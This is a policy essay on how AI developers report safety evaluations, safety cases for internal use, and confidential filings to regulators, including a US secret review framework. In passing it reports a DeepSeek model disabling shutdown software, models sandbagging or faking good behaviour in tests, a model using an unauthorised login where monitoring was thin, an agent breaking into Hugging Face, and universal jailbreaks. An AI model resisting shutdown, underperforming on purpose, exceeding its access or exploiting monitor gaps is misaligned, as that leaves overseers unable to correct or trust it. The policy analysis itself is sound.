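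A full safety argument also explains how the developer ran the test and how hard it tried to draw out the model's best performance. Researchers call this elicitation, and it covers the choice of prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing time. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers elicited it poorly, or that a safety filter refused to answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests AI models, addressed the last possibility in a few lines of its public assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content off throughout. The model exceeded every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of knowledge, while its results on longer tasks, performed as an agent, were strong but less conclusive. Because SecureBio disclosed that the filter was off, readers know that these scores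 measure the model itself and not the protected product that customers use.

Results need a measure of uncertainty. For example, if the troubleshooting test had 48 questions and the model got 26 right, it would score 54%, below the 60% threshold. The usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of questions, which here gives 14 percentage points. A reader who sees only "54%, below threshold" can't tell that the model's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%, and so could be above the threshold.

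The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* is a small example of how published detail helps readers interpret results, though it concerns harmful content and not catastrophic risk. Scores on prompts about hate fell from 0.904 for the previous model to 0.827, and scores on sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806. OpenAI marked only the smaller drop as statistically significant. Without that mark, most readers would have worried about the larger drop instead.

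If the tests don't rule out a dangerous ability, the safety argument depends on the safeguards, and the report has to cover them as carefully as the tests. Readers need to know who attacked the safeguards, for how long, with what range of methods, and how often the attacks worked. A claim that a filter blocks 99% of attempts means little without the number of attempts and who devised them. Readers also need to know where the safeguards run, as the gap in their coverage of Anthropic's contractor traffic showed.

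A report should also give the best argument against its own conclusion. For the troubleshooting test, this argument might be that a third of the questions concern techniques a weapon-maker would never use. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the evidence that would have changed their conclusion and to report notable disagreements over what the results mean. Signatories of the EU's code must already do something similar in their reports to the AI Office.

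Finally, the reader needs to know what the developer decided, who decided it, and which evidence settled the matter. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report how long staff had to interpret the results before release. This is useful to know because results that arrived the evening before the launch probably didn't influence it.

### How STREAM scores a report

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues drafted it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies (which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help). It also covers little about safeguards beyond which ones were active during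 a test.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the test's relevance to a threat
- how its makers built and graded it
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- a baseline for comparison, usually the scores of human experts
- the interpretation of the results

McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum for each criterion, worth half a point, and a fuller requirement, worth one point. For the criterion on sample questions, a developer earns half a point by publishing one question with an answer, and may redact the dangerous parts. To earn the full point, it must also tell readers whether the question is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance.

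STREAM counts only information in the report itself, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. A developer gets no credit, for example, for human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper. STREAM also measures only reporting. A developer could get a perfect score by fully describing a poor test, since readers could then see that the test was poor. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

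*Evaluation Cards* (2026) extends the idea to AI benchmarks more generally. It proposes a display that shows, next to a model's score, which information the developer left out. The display gives no grades, so that readers can draw their own conclusions about the omissions.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the industry as a whole would probably score lower. All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their scores to the companies and considered any objections.

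Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (one set applies when people grade the answers, another when a model does), which left 23. For 16 of these, at least one report met the minimum on at least one test, and for eight, at least one report met the criterion in full. The documentation for any single test met far fewer criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another of its tests met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

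Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models must find the faults in laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind reported the margin of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no margin of error. Including both would have improved each company's report.

No report met the other seven criteria. None printed a sample question, described elicitation in full, or specified concretely what results would have changed the conclusion. Omitting sample questions is easier to excuse than omitting the results that would have changed the conclusion. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio says that for most tasks in its private tests it doesn't give AI companies the solutions or scoring information, and that it reports only summary statistics so that they can't tune their models to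 particular tasks. A developer can't publish answers it has never seen, but it can always state what would have changed its mind.

Those reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Their scores describe best practice in spring 2025, before developers could have read the standard.

### What developers publish

Researchers have examined safety frameworks in a similar way. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

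Stelling and colleagues' comparison between companies is more telling than a low score against nuclear-industry practice, which they acknowledge may not mean much for so young a field. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall must have causes other than a lack of known methods. The gap is widest for governance (who decides, who can object and who checks), where such a company would score 75% and the median company scores 20%.

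Much of the problem is vague wording. Most companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to act as appropriate. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, since they tend to use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Until the commitments become more specific, at least, this vagueness weakens the argument that publication lets people hold companies to their word. The scores also reflect only whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether the company keeps it.

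Several developers have since published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its reviewers still found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. These are the overall grades and the three that bear most on disclosure:

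| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
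| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Besides disclosure, the information-sharing grade reflects whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

Mistral came last even though it signed the whole EU code. A company could get a low public grade because it sends most of its safety writing to regulators in Brussels or because it has written very little. The public can't tell which is true of Mistral, and supporters of publication make roughly this complaint about confidential filing.

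The research firm SemiAnalysis used a simpler measure for Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). It could match a published safety result to the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), and in only nine was the result available by launch. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

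Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tests its flagship and releases it in ten sizes would therefore get credit for one release in ten. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these rates and gave no American figure for comparison. The count shows that outsiders can check very little about these models, but it doesn't measure how much testing the companies did in private.

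Staff of some of the same companies (Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent) are listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for evaluation results that are "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". The paper does not commit their employers to anything, and results can be reviewable without being public.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is one of the fuller documents any developer has published. In it, Anthropic argued that its models as a whole posed very low risk, and devoted separate sections to dangers such as automated AI research. This gave METR a specific argument to review.

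Meta's reporting on its models in 2025 was much thinner. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a side-by-side comparison from July of that year, records that Meta mentioned expert-designed tests and red-teaming for chemical, biological and similar weapons but gave no details and no quantitative results. A reader could learn that Meta had tested something. (Meta has since published a more detailed framework and risen from sixth place to fourth in the institute's index.)

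The February report also shows the limits of a public argument. Nobody could have found the contractor gap by reading the report, because Anthropic evidently didn't know about it yet. Readers can test an argument's logic and notice missing evidence, but they can't check whether a filter is running. ARI and the California Report are therefore right that publication needs to be backed by verification.

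### Whether the public can interpret such reports

Few people can interpret the results of a virology benchmark, and a frightening number without context could mislead more people than publishing nothing would. But most people don't need to read these reports, just as patients don't need to read clinical trials. They need specialists who don't work for the developer to read the reports for them, and some already do.

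Reed and colleagues give two cases in which outside analysis changed how a published result should be interpreted. In one, OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI disclosed that it had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, where a model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably hit a ceiling, which hid a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

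In the other case, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not whether the scores were worrying. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Reed and colleagues disclose that the virology comparison is weaker because the experts took the test in a harder format than the model did.

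Both cases corrected the impression a careful reader would have formed, though neither revealed a false statement by a company. Both depended on details the developer had published or on a model outsiders could test. They are better evidence for publication than the examples from confidential testers that Charnock and colleagues rely on.

Readers have also caught companies weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues likewise found framework revisions that made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. Rewriting a promise before it falls due isn't exactly breaking it. Outsiders could notice these changes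 only because both versions were public, and a published log of changes with reasons would have made them easier to notice.

Ordinary news articles can also report a result with its qualifications. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes work by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that tested a DeepSeek model through its public interface, without the company's help. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The article gives both numbers and Fangcun's caution that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

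The objection is stronger when applied to the number of competent readers. Reed and colleagues scored three reports on a single kind of test. Two people assessed most of the tests separately, and the group then met to settle differences, occasionally by vote. Reviewing each of Anthropic's long risk reports as carefully would take far more work. A common format would help, and STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, supplies a three-page template. But many of the people best able to read these documents already work for organisations that see confidential material. Staff of METR and SecureBio, which both test models for developers before release, helped write STREAM.

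## The case for full reports to regulators and summaries for the public

Some researchers would design the whole reporting system around readers who can see confidential material. A developer would tell a regulator everything relevant it knows and give the public a summary.

The argument for giving regulators fuller reports is that they can do more with the information than the public can. A member of the public who reads that a model got past its monitors can complain or cancel a subscription. A government can ask for more tests, bring in its own weapons specialists or take the company to court, but it will do these things badly if it sees only what the company was willing to show its competitors. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology and financial regulators get privileged access to new products.

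Some of the information a regulator needs would help attackers, rivals or a malicious employee if it were public. Nobody can take back a published passage once others have copied it, but a regulator that has the full report can release a withheld passage later if secrecy turns out to be unnecessary.

Charnock and colleagues describe an episode that fits this view. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks (techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. If the testers had published their findings immediately, attackers would have learned of the weaknesses before the companies had fixed them.

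### What developers want and what researchers want

Developers and researchers both defend this arrangement, but they don't mean quite the same thing by it.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it supported both the public transparency reports and the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. It said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Its reasons for withholding material are partly commercial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of what it redacts from its Risk Reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, gives a safety reason, warning in a passage that *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) quotes that "greater transparency can create information hazards in high-risk domains".

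Developers have promised governments less than a full report. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, says the company aims to share relevant information with governments if it judges that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The information may include test results and mitigation plans, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". Stelling and colleagues gave the company half marks for sharing information with governments and industry peers, because of words like "may" and "aim to". On these terms, a government would receive information about a model only after the developer had judged it dangerous, and that information might be incomplete.

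Researchers ask for more. Delaney and colleagues want reports to regulators to be as complete as reasonably possible. Where a regulator has the legal authority to ask, they think that confidentiality alone is not a good enough reason to withhold material safety information. (Researchers and developers are not entirely separate groups. Kolt worked on his proposal at Google DeepMind, and two of his co-authors were employees there.)

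The arrangement also depends on which government bodies receive the reports. An office that holds every developer's unredacted reports is an attractive target because together they reveal the industry's weak points. Kolt and colleagues would therefore send information only to government bodies that can keep it secure, understand it, act on it and stay independent. They would also divide it by field, so a cybersecurity agency and a biosecurity agency might each receive only what concerns its own work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes such precautions at a small organisation, which sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

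### A guide to reporting on internal use

SB 53, RAISE and the EU code all address internal use, but they leave developers to decide most of what a report on it contains. Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to fill that gap. They propose one format that would work under all three and deliberately go beyond the legal minimum.

They ask developers to make a safety case against two threats. One is AI misbehaviour, in which a model does harm on its own initiative, perhaps by underperforming on purpose in a test. The other is insider threats, in which an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with a model, possibly for a foreign government. (They leave out ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code from a model that was out of its depth.)

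For each threat, the developer has to consider three factors:

- means: whether the model or person has the ability to do the harm and hide it
- motive: whether the model or person is inclined to do it
- opportunity: whether access rules, monitoring and other safeguards leave a chance to do it undetected

Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so in principle a developer could rest its case on the absence of any one. Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three in case one argument fails. They expect arguments that a model lacks the means to weaken first, because models keep improving. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity hold up best when people regularly test the controls by attacking them. In the long run, they think, the case will depend mainly on motive, which is hard to assess because models sometimes fake good behaviour in tests.

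The evidence on AI misbehaviour is fairly technical. For means, a developer would report benchmark scores and how much of its real research the model does, for instance the share of engineering tasks the model can complete in the company's own code. For motive, it would report "honeypot" tests, in which the model seems to have an unwatched chance to act against the developer, and any odd behaviour staff have noticed in ordinary use. Delaney and colleagues want a low bar for including such behaviour, to catch warning signs early. For opportunity, the developer would report what the model has permission to do, how much of the model's code goes into production without human review, and what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitors catch.

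For insider threats, the developer would report how much more its internal model helps with dangerous work than public models do, and whether the model refuses harmful requests from staff. Both are evidence about whether insiders have the means to cause harm. Background checks and security violations are evidence about motive. For opportunity, the developer would report the number of people at each level of access, how it logs their use of the model, and the results of penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weak points).

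The safety case only has to show that internal use adds little to the risk from AI systems and other tools that the public can already get. This is a sensible way to isolate what one company adds, but if every developer keeps releasing more capable models, the baseline will rise, and each new internal model could pass while the total risk keeps growing.

#### When a new report is due

The developer asks three questions, the first of which is whether the system is riskier than anything it has released. The system could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a new method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. A new tool or an edited system prompt is not enough by itself.

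If the system is riskier, the developer checks whether its last safety case still holds. A rise in any of the three factors can invalidate the case, and so can a serious unforeseen incident. If the case no longer holds, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator an update of either the whole case or the part that failed. A developer that has no safety case yet must submit a full one.

If the old case still holds, the developer needs a new report only if three months have passed since the last one. This quarterly report can largely repeat the previous one when little has changed. It is a backstop, because many small changes can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the developer assessed.

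Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. If the model's skill at finding software flaws invalidated the previous safety case that day, the regulator would have had a report under the rule by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic could still have used the model for up to two weeks before the regulator received the report. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* recommends that developers share the early components of a dangerous capability as soon as they identify them, which could give a government more warning.

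The developer decides whether its own safety case has failed, and this is the weak point of the 14-day rule. Charnock and colleagues broadly support the approach, but they note that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce and worry that frequent triggers could tempt companies to rush their reports.

#### What goes in the annex

Delaney and colleagues think reporting on AI misbehaviour is more suitable for a public summary than reporting on insider threats, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The developer should consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the summary. Reporting on insider threats goes to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious insider could exploit details of access rules, monitoring and vetting. For the same reason, companies rarely publish penetration tests.

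This division seems right for details but too broad when applied to whole subjects, because an outsider can learn that a weakness exists, or used to exist, without learning how to exploit it. Anthropic's contractor episode concerned people with access to models whose filters were off, so a strict reading would put all of it in the annex, and the public might never have heard of it. Yet Anthropic had closed the gap by the time it published, and the disclosure probably helped attackers very little. Anthropic had also publicly conceded in its February Risk Report, in a passage that Delaney and colleagues cite, that it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders.

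### The risk in publishing each kind of information

Charnock and colleagues ask what could go wrong if a developer published the information they want disclosed. They sort these disclosures into four categories.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Risk in publishing it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; benchmark scores; share of internal computing that goes to these models | Rivals learn the company's strategy, or speed up their own automated research to keep pace | Tell regulators and auditors about related models first and the public after a short delay; publish normalised figures for computing; keep figures that the developer can't safely summarise for trusted parties |
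| Usage | Types of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Rivals learn how the company works; high autonomy attracts criticism | Publish a general account; give trusted parties the details of specific workflows and autonomy |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place; how the company has tested them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers learn of weak points; poor results embarrass the company | Publish a redacted or general account; send the sensitive documents through secure channels |
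| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; roughly how many people have access; how the company reviews its practices | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or use a rival's weaker practices as an excuse | Publish a summary; let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

A normalised figure shows change without showing scale. For example, a company could publish that it used 1.5 times as much computing power on a task as last quarter, but withhold the number of processor-hours.

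Charnock and colleagues distinguish between safety mitigations that train a model to behave well and those that catch the model, or a user, behaving badly. They see little security risk in publishing the training methods, which generally don't reveal specific weaknesses, whereas a description of a monitor might. Kolt and colleagues had found it harder to separate what can be published from what can't, because an advanced method for making a model behave well is a safety measure but also part of what makes the model good, so a company may regard it as a trade secret.

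Some risks in the table are stronger reasons than others for withholding information from the public. The risk of helping an attacker is a reason to withhold details for as long as the weakness lasts. Embarrassment is a much weaker reason, and supporters of full publication would probably say that embarrassing careless companies is part of the purpose. Charnock and colleagues admit that publishing only a general summary can't fully remove the worry about embarrassment, since a regulator may also dislike what it reads. They reply that a company is better off finding a bad practice before it causes an incident.

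They also name four disclosures to start with, which they think bring large benefits at little cost:

- the concerning behaviours that the company watches for, and its planned responses
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

Charnock and colleagues see minimal downside to disclosing how much of this work experts review and what methods they use. But in their appendix they suggest that fuller disclosure, including the defects found, may belong in private reports because it could reveal gaps in oversight. For now, they let developers decide what to publish and what to share in confidence.

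### One quarter's report, item by item

Governments have a similar problem when they share information about AI with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on the two countries' AI safety institutes (AISIs), proposes asking whether the information is proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. The institutes would share low-risk information by default, consider borderline cases more carefully, and share the most sensitive material only with specific trusted allies. A developer can make most of its decisions about a public summary by asking the same two questions.

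Imagine a developer that uses an unreleased model as a coding and research agent. Its report for January to March 2027 has eight items.

| Item | Public summary | Regulator only | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes code, runs experiments and produces training data | The types of task | Filing: the specific workflows | Types of task tell rivals little, but workflows may be trade secrets |
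| Its score on a public software benchmark jumped from 48% to 63% | Both scores | Filing: prompts, tools and full method | Readers can follow the pace of progress, and developers often publish such scores anyway |
| Running it took 1.5 times as much computing power as last quarter | The ratio | Filing: processor-hours | The ratio shows growth without revealing the company's total capacity |
| Monitors covered 92% of the tasks it carried out as an agent | See below | Filing: coverage for each type of work | The average hides a gap |
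| In a test, monitors caught 41 of 50 planted bad actions | The result and the number of trials | Filing: the nine misses | The rate helps readers judge the monitors, and the misses could help someone get past them |
| The model used a login that nobody had given it, to reach training files | What happened in outline, how serious it was and how staff found out | Filing: logs, cause and repair | Readers need the warning sign but not the route |
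| 640 people have access, 35 of them to a version without safety filters | "Several hundred", with tighter limits on some versions | Annex: counts and criteria for each level | Exact figures could help someone looking for an insider to recruit |
| Two people are under review for breaking security rules | That the company has a review process | Annex: totals and the company's response | The details could identify people or show what the company fails to notice |

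The two papers differ on staff access. Charnock and colleagues list the approximate number of people with access among their disclosures, while Delaney and colleagues put the counts in the annex. "Several hundred" is a compromise that would let a reader distinguish this company from one where 50,000 people can access an unfiltered model, without helping a recruiter much.

The 92% monitoring figure is harder to interpret because it combines very different rates of coverage. Suppose the model carried out 100,000 tasks in the quarter, 10,000 of which affected the training of the next model. Monitors covered 88,000 of the other 90,000 tasks, but only 4,000 of the 10,000 training tasks, where sabotage would do the most lasting damage. Overall coverage was therefore 92%, while coverage of the training tasks was 40%. The model used the unauthorised login during an unmonitored training task, and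 an engineer noticed by chance two days later.

The developer could publish this statement: "Our monitors covered 92% of agent tasks and caught 82% of planted bad actions. They recorded no serious misbehaviour. Separately, an engineer identified one unauthorised login, which we have fixed." Every sentence is true, but a reader would reasonably multiply the two percentages and conclude that the monitors had about a 75% chance of catching a bad action (0.92 × 0.82). For training tasks, the chance is about 33% (0.40 × 0.82), even if the monitors work as well there as they did in the test. The reader would also have no reason to connect the login with a gap in monitoring.

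Publishing the breakdown would correct the impression, but anyone planning sabotage would learn where to do it, and a misbehaving model might read the breakdown too. The two questions above imply that the developer should keep the breakdown private, but neither covers whether knowing the missing fact would change a reader's conclusion, as it plainly would here.

The developer can solve most of this by keeping the number private and changing the claim. It could write that monitoring covered most tasks but was much weaker in some work that matters for the safety of future models, that the unauthorised login happened there, and that the regulator has the figures. It could add that it will publish them once it has closed the gap. The delay that Charnock and colleagues propose for information about related models would suit this case. The new claim still reveals some information, but staff who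 do that work probably know about the gap already, and the public would no longer have a falsely comforting number.

### Keeping the summary honest

As the example shows, a serious objection to this arrangement is that the developer writes the summary and can mislead readers without stating anything false. The developer chooses which average to publish, which facts to put side by side and which to leave out, and readers can't see the filing to check the summary against it.

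Part of the remedy is to make omissions visible. Delaney and colleagues ask a developer that omits any of their categories of evidence to explain why it would be uninformative in its case. Otherwise, a reader can't tell a deliberate omission from a failure to look. They cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR explained that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited abilities as an agent. They ask for these explanations in reports to regulators, but the public needs them at least as much.

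The contents page of Anthropic's February Risk Report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", between one on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Readers can see that an appendix is missing, which is better than not knowing, but they can't tell from the entry what it covers or whether it would change their view of the risk.

Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its conclusion. That would have helped in the example, because the obvious argument against the developer's reassuring summary is that monitoring was weakest where it mattered most.

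Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could base their public reports on the confidential quarterly ones and redact what is sensitive. They propose this to save work, but it would also let readers see where material had been removed, provided the developer marks the redactions. If the developer wrote a fresh summary instead, it could omit the same material without readers noticing.

A stronger remedy would be a duty to keep the public summary consistent with the regulatory filing. Neither paper proposes one outright, though SB 53's ban on misleading statements would cover some of the same conduct. The duty could require that someone who has read the filing be able to accept every conclusion in the summary without adding a qualification. The summary could be much less detailed, but if a withheld fact would change a reasonable reader's conclusion, the developer would have to publish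 the fact, soften the summary's conclusion, or state that it is withholding information that counts against that conclusion. The rewritten sentence about 92% coverage would meet this requirement, but the original would not.

A company could easily get around a duty of consistency by making its filing as uninformative as its public summary. The duty therefore needs a minimum standard for the filing, and the guide's categories of evidence, with its rule on explaining omissions, would be a reasonable start. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a company that has to hand over its test results may run fewer rigorous tests. They suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting.

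Someone also has to compare the full report with the summary. The regulator has both, so it could publish a sentence on whether anything withheld would change the summary's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the information redacted by the participating companies was important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and tells readers what they most want to know about the redactions. A standard rating, one of the options in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would be less detailed but would make companies easier to compare, if the reviews behind the ratings were similar enough.

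None of this helps when the filing itself is wrong. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that others can use against them. That may be true of deliberate deception, but developers can also leave out problems they don't know about. Anthropic went about eleven months without noticing the gap on its contractor platforms, and any summary and filing from that period could have matched while both left it out. Delaney and colleagues accept that reports can't replace working safeguards, and that their value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

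## The case for review inside government without publication

A government can also test frontier models itself, resolve any problems privately with the developer, and tell the public little about either. The United States moved in this direction on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

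### What the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Homeland Security acts through its civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capability counts, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

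The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building is covered, and can give them access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and officials also work together to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release as press accounts often say, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

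The order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Unlike the EU's code, it also doesn't ask developers for any documents, such as a safety case. Officials who have only the model can test what it does, but they can't find out, for example, whether the developer's monitoring covers its own staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says companies that take part may still face probing questions about training data and red-teaming. It also warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

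### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework on time but did not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests and, as Axios reads it, the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. A White House official replied that the administration didn't have to "broadcast" unclassified material. The next day, staff went through the document with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Those at the meeting could not scan or photograph it, and a month later they were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026).

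The public knows the framework's contents mainly from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several parts of the administration run the review. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits employees' access.

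The limit on employees could reduce the risk from internal use, but only late in a model's development, because officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release. Staff may have used a model for weeks by then. In July, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally, running on an unreleased model, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The framework includes no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

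The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they were considering extending it to them. This is an awkward gap for a national security review because the excluded models include the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

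The framework was still unpublished around 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed, according to Michelle De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). By November the centre had a new name, no permanent leader and instructions to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

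### Reasons to keep the review secret

There is a serious case for secrecy, though the White House has hardly argued for it in public. Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside input.

A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to spies and criminals as well as to defenders. Publishing detailed results could show other governments what American agencies can exploit. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to confirm flaws and coordinate patches, which is easier if attackers don't learn of the flaws first. A column in Semafor argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials had wanted roughly this in May, with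 the government getting first access to new models without blocking their release.

Tests can also lose their value once developers know them. A company could train a model to fail the tasks in the test while leaving the underlying skill intact, or strengthen its safeguards against only those tasks. SecureBio withholds the answers to its biology tests from developers for a similar reason.

The NSA presumably also knows more than any company about what foreign hackers can already do. It can compare a new model with threats that are themselves secret, and a review that outsiders could check in full would have to leave that comparison out. (The Congressional Research Service notes a cost here, because federal systems holding so much detail about models and threats could become a target.)

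These are good reasons to hide test questions, some results and intelligence, but much weaker reasons to hide the framework, which should mostly contain rules on who takes part, for how long and under what confidentiality terms. The Semafor columnist concedes that secret approval doesn't inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines that way, but argues that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because AI safety is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s. But if the document contains so little, publishing it would do little harm.

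### Companies, the public and the risk of licensing

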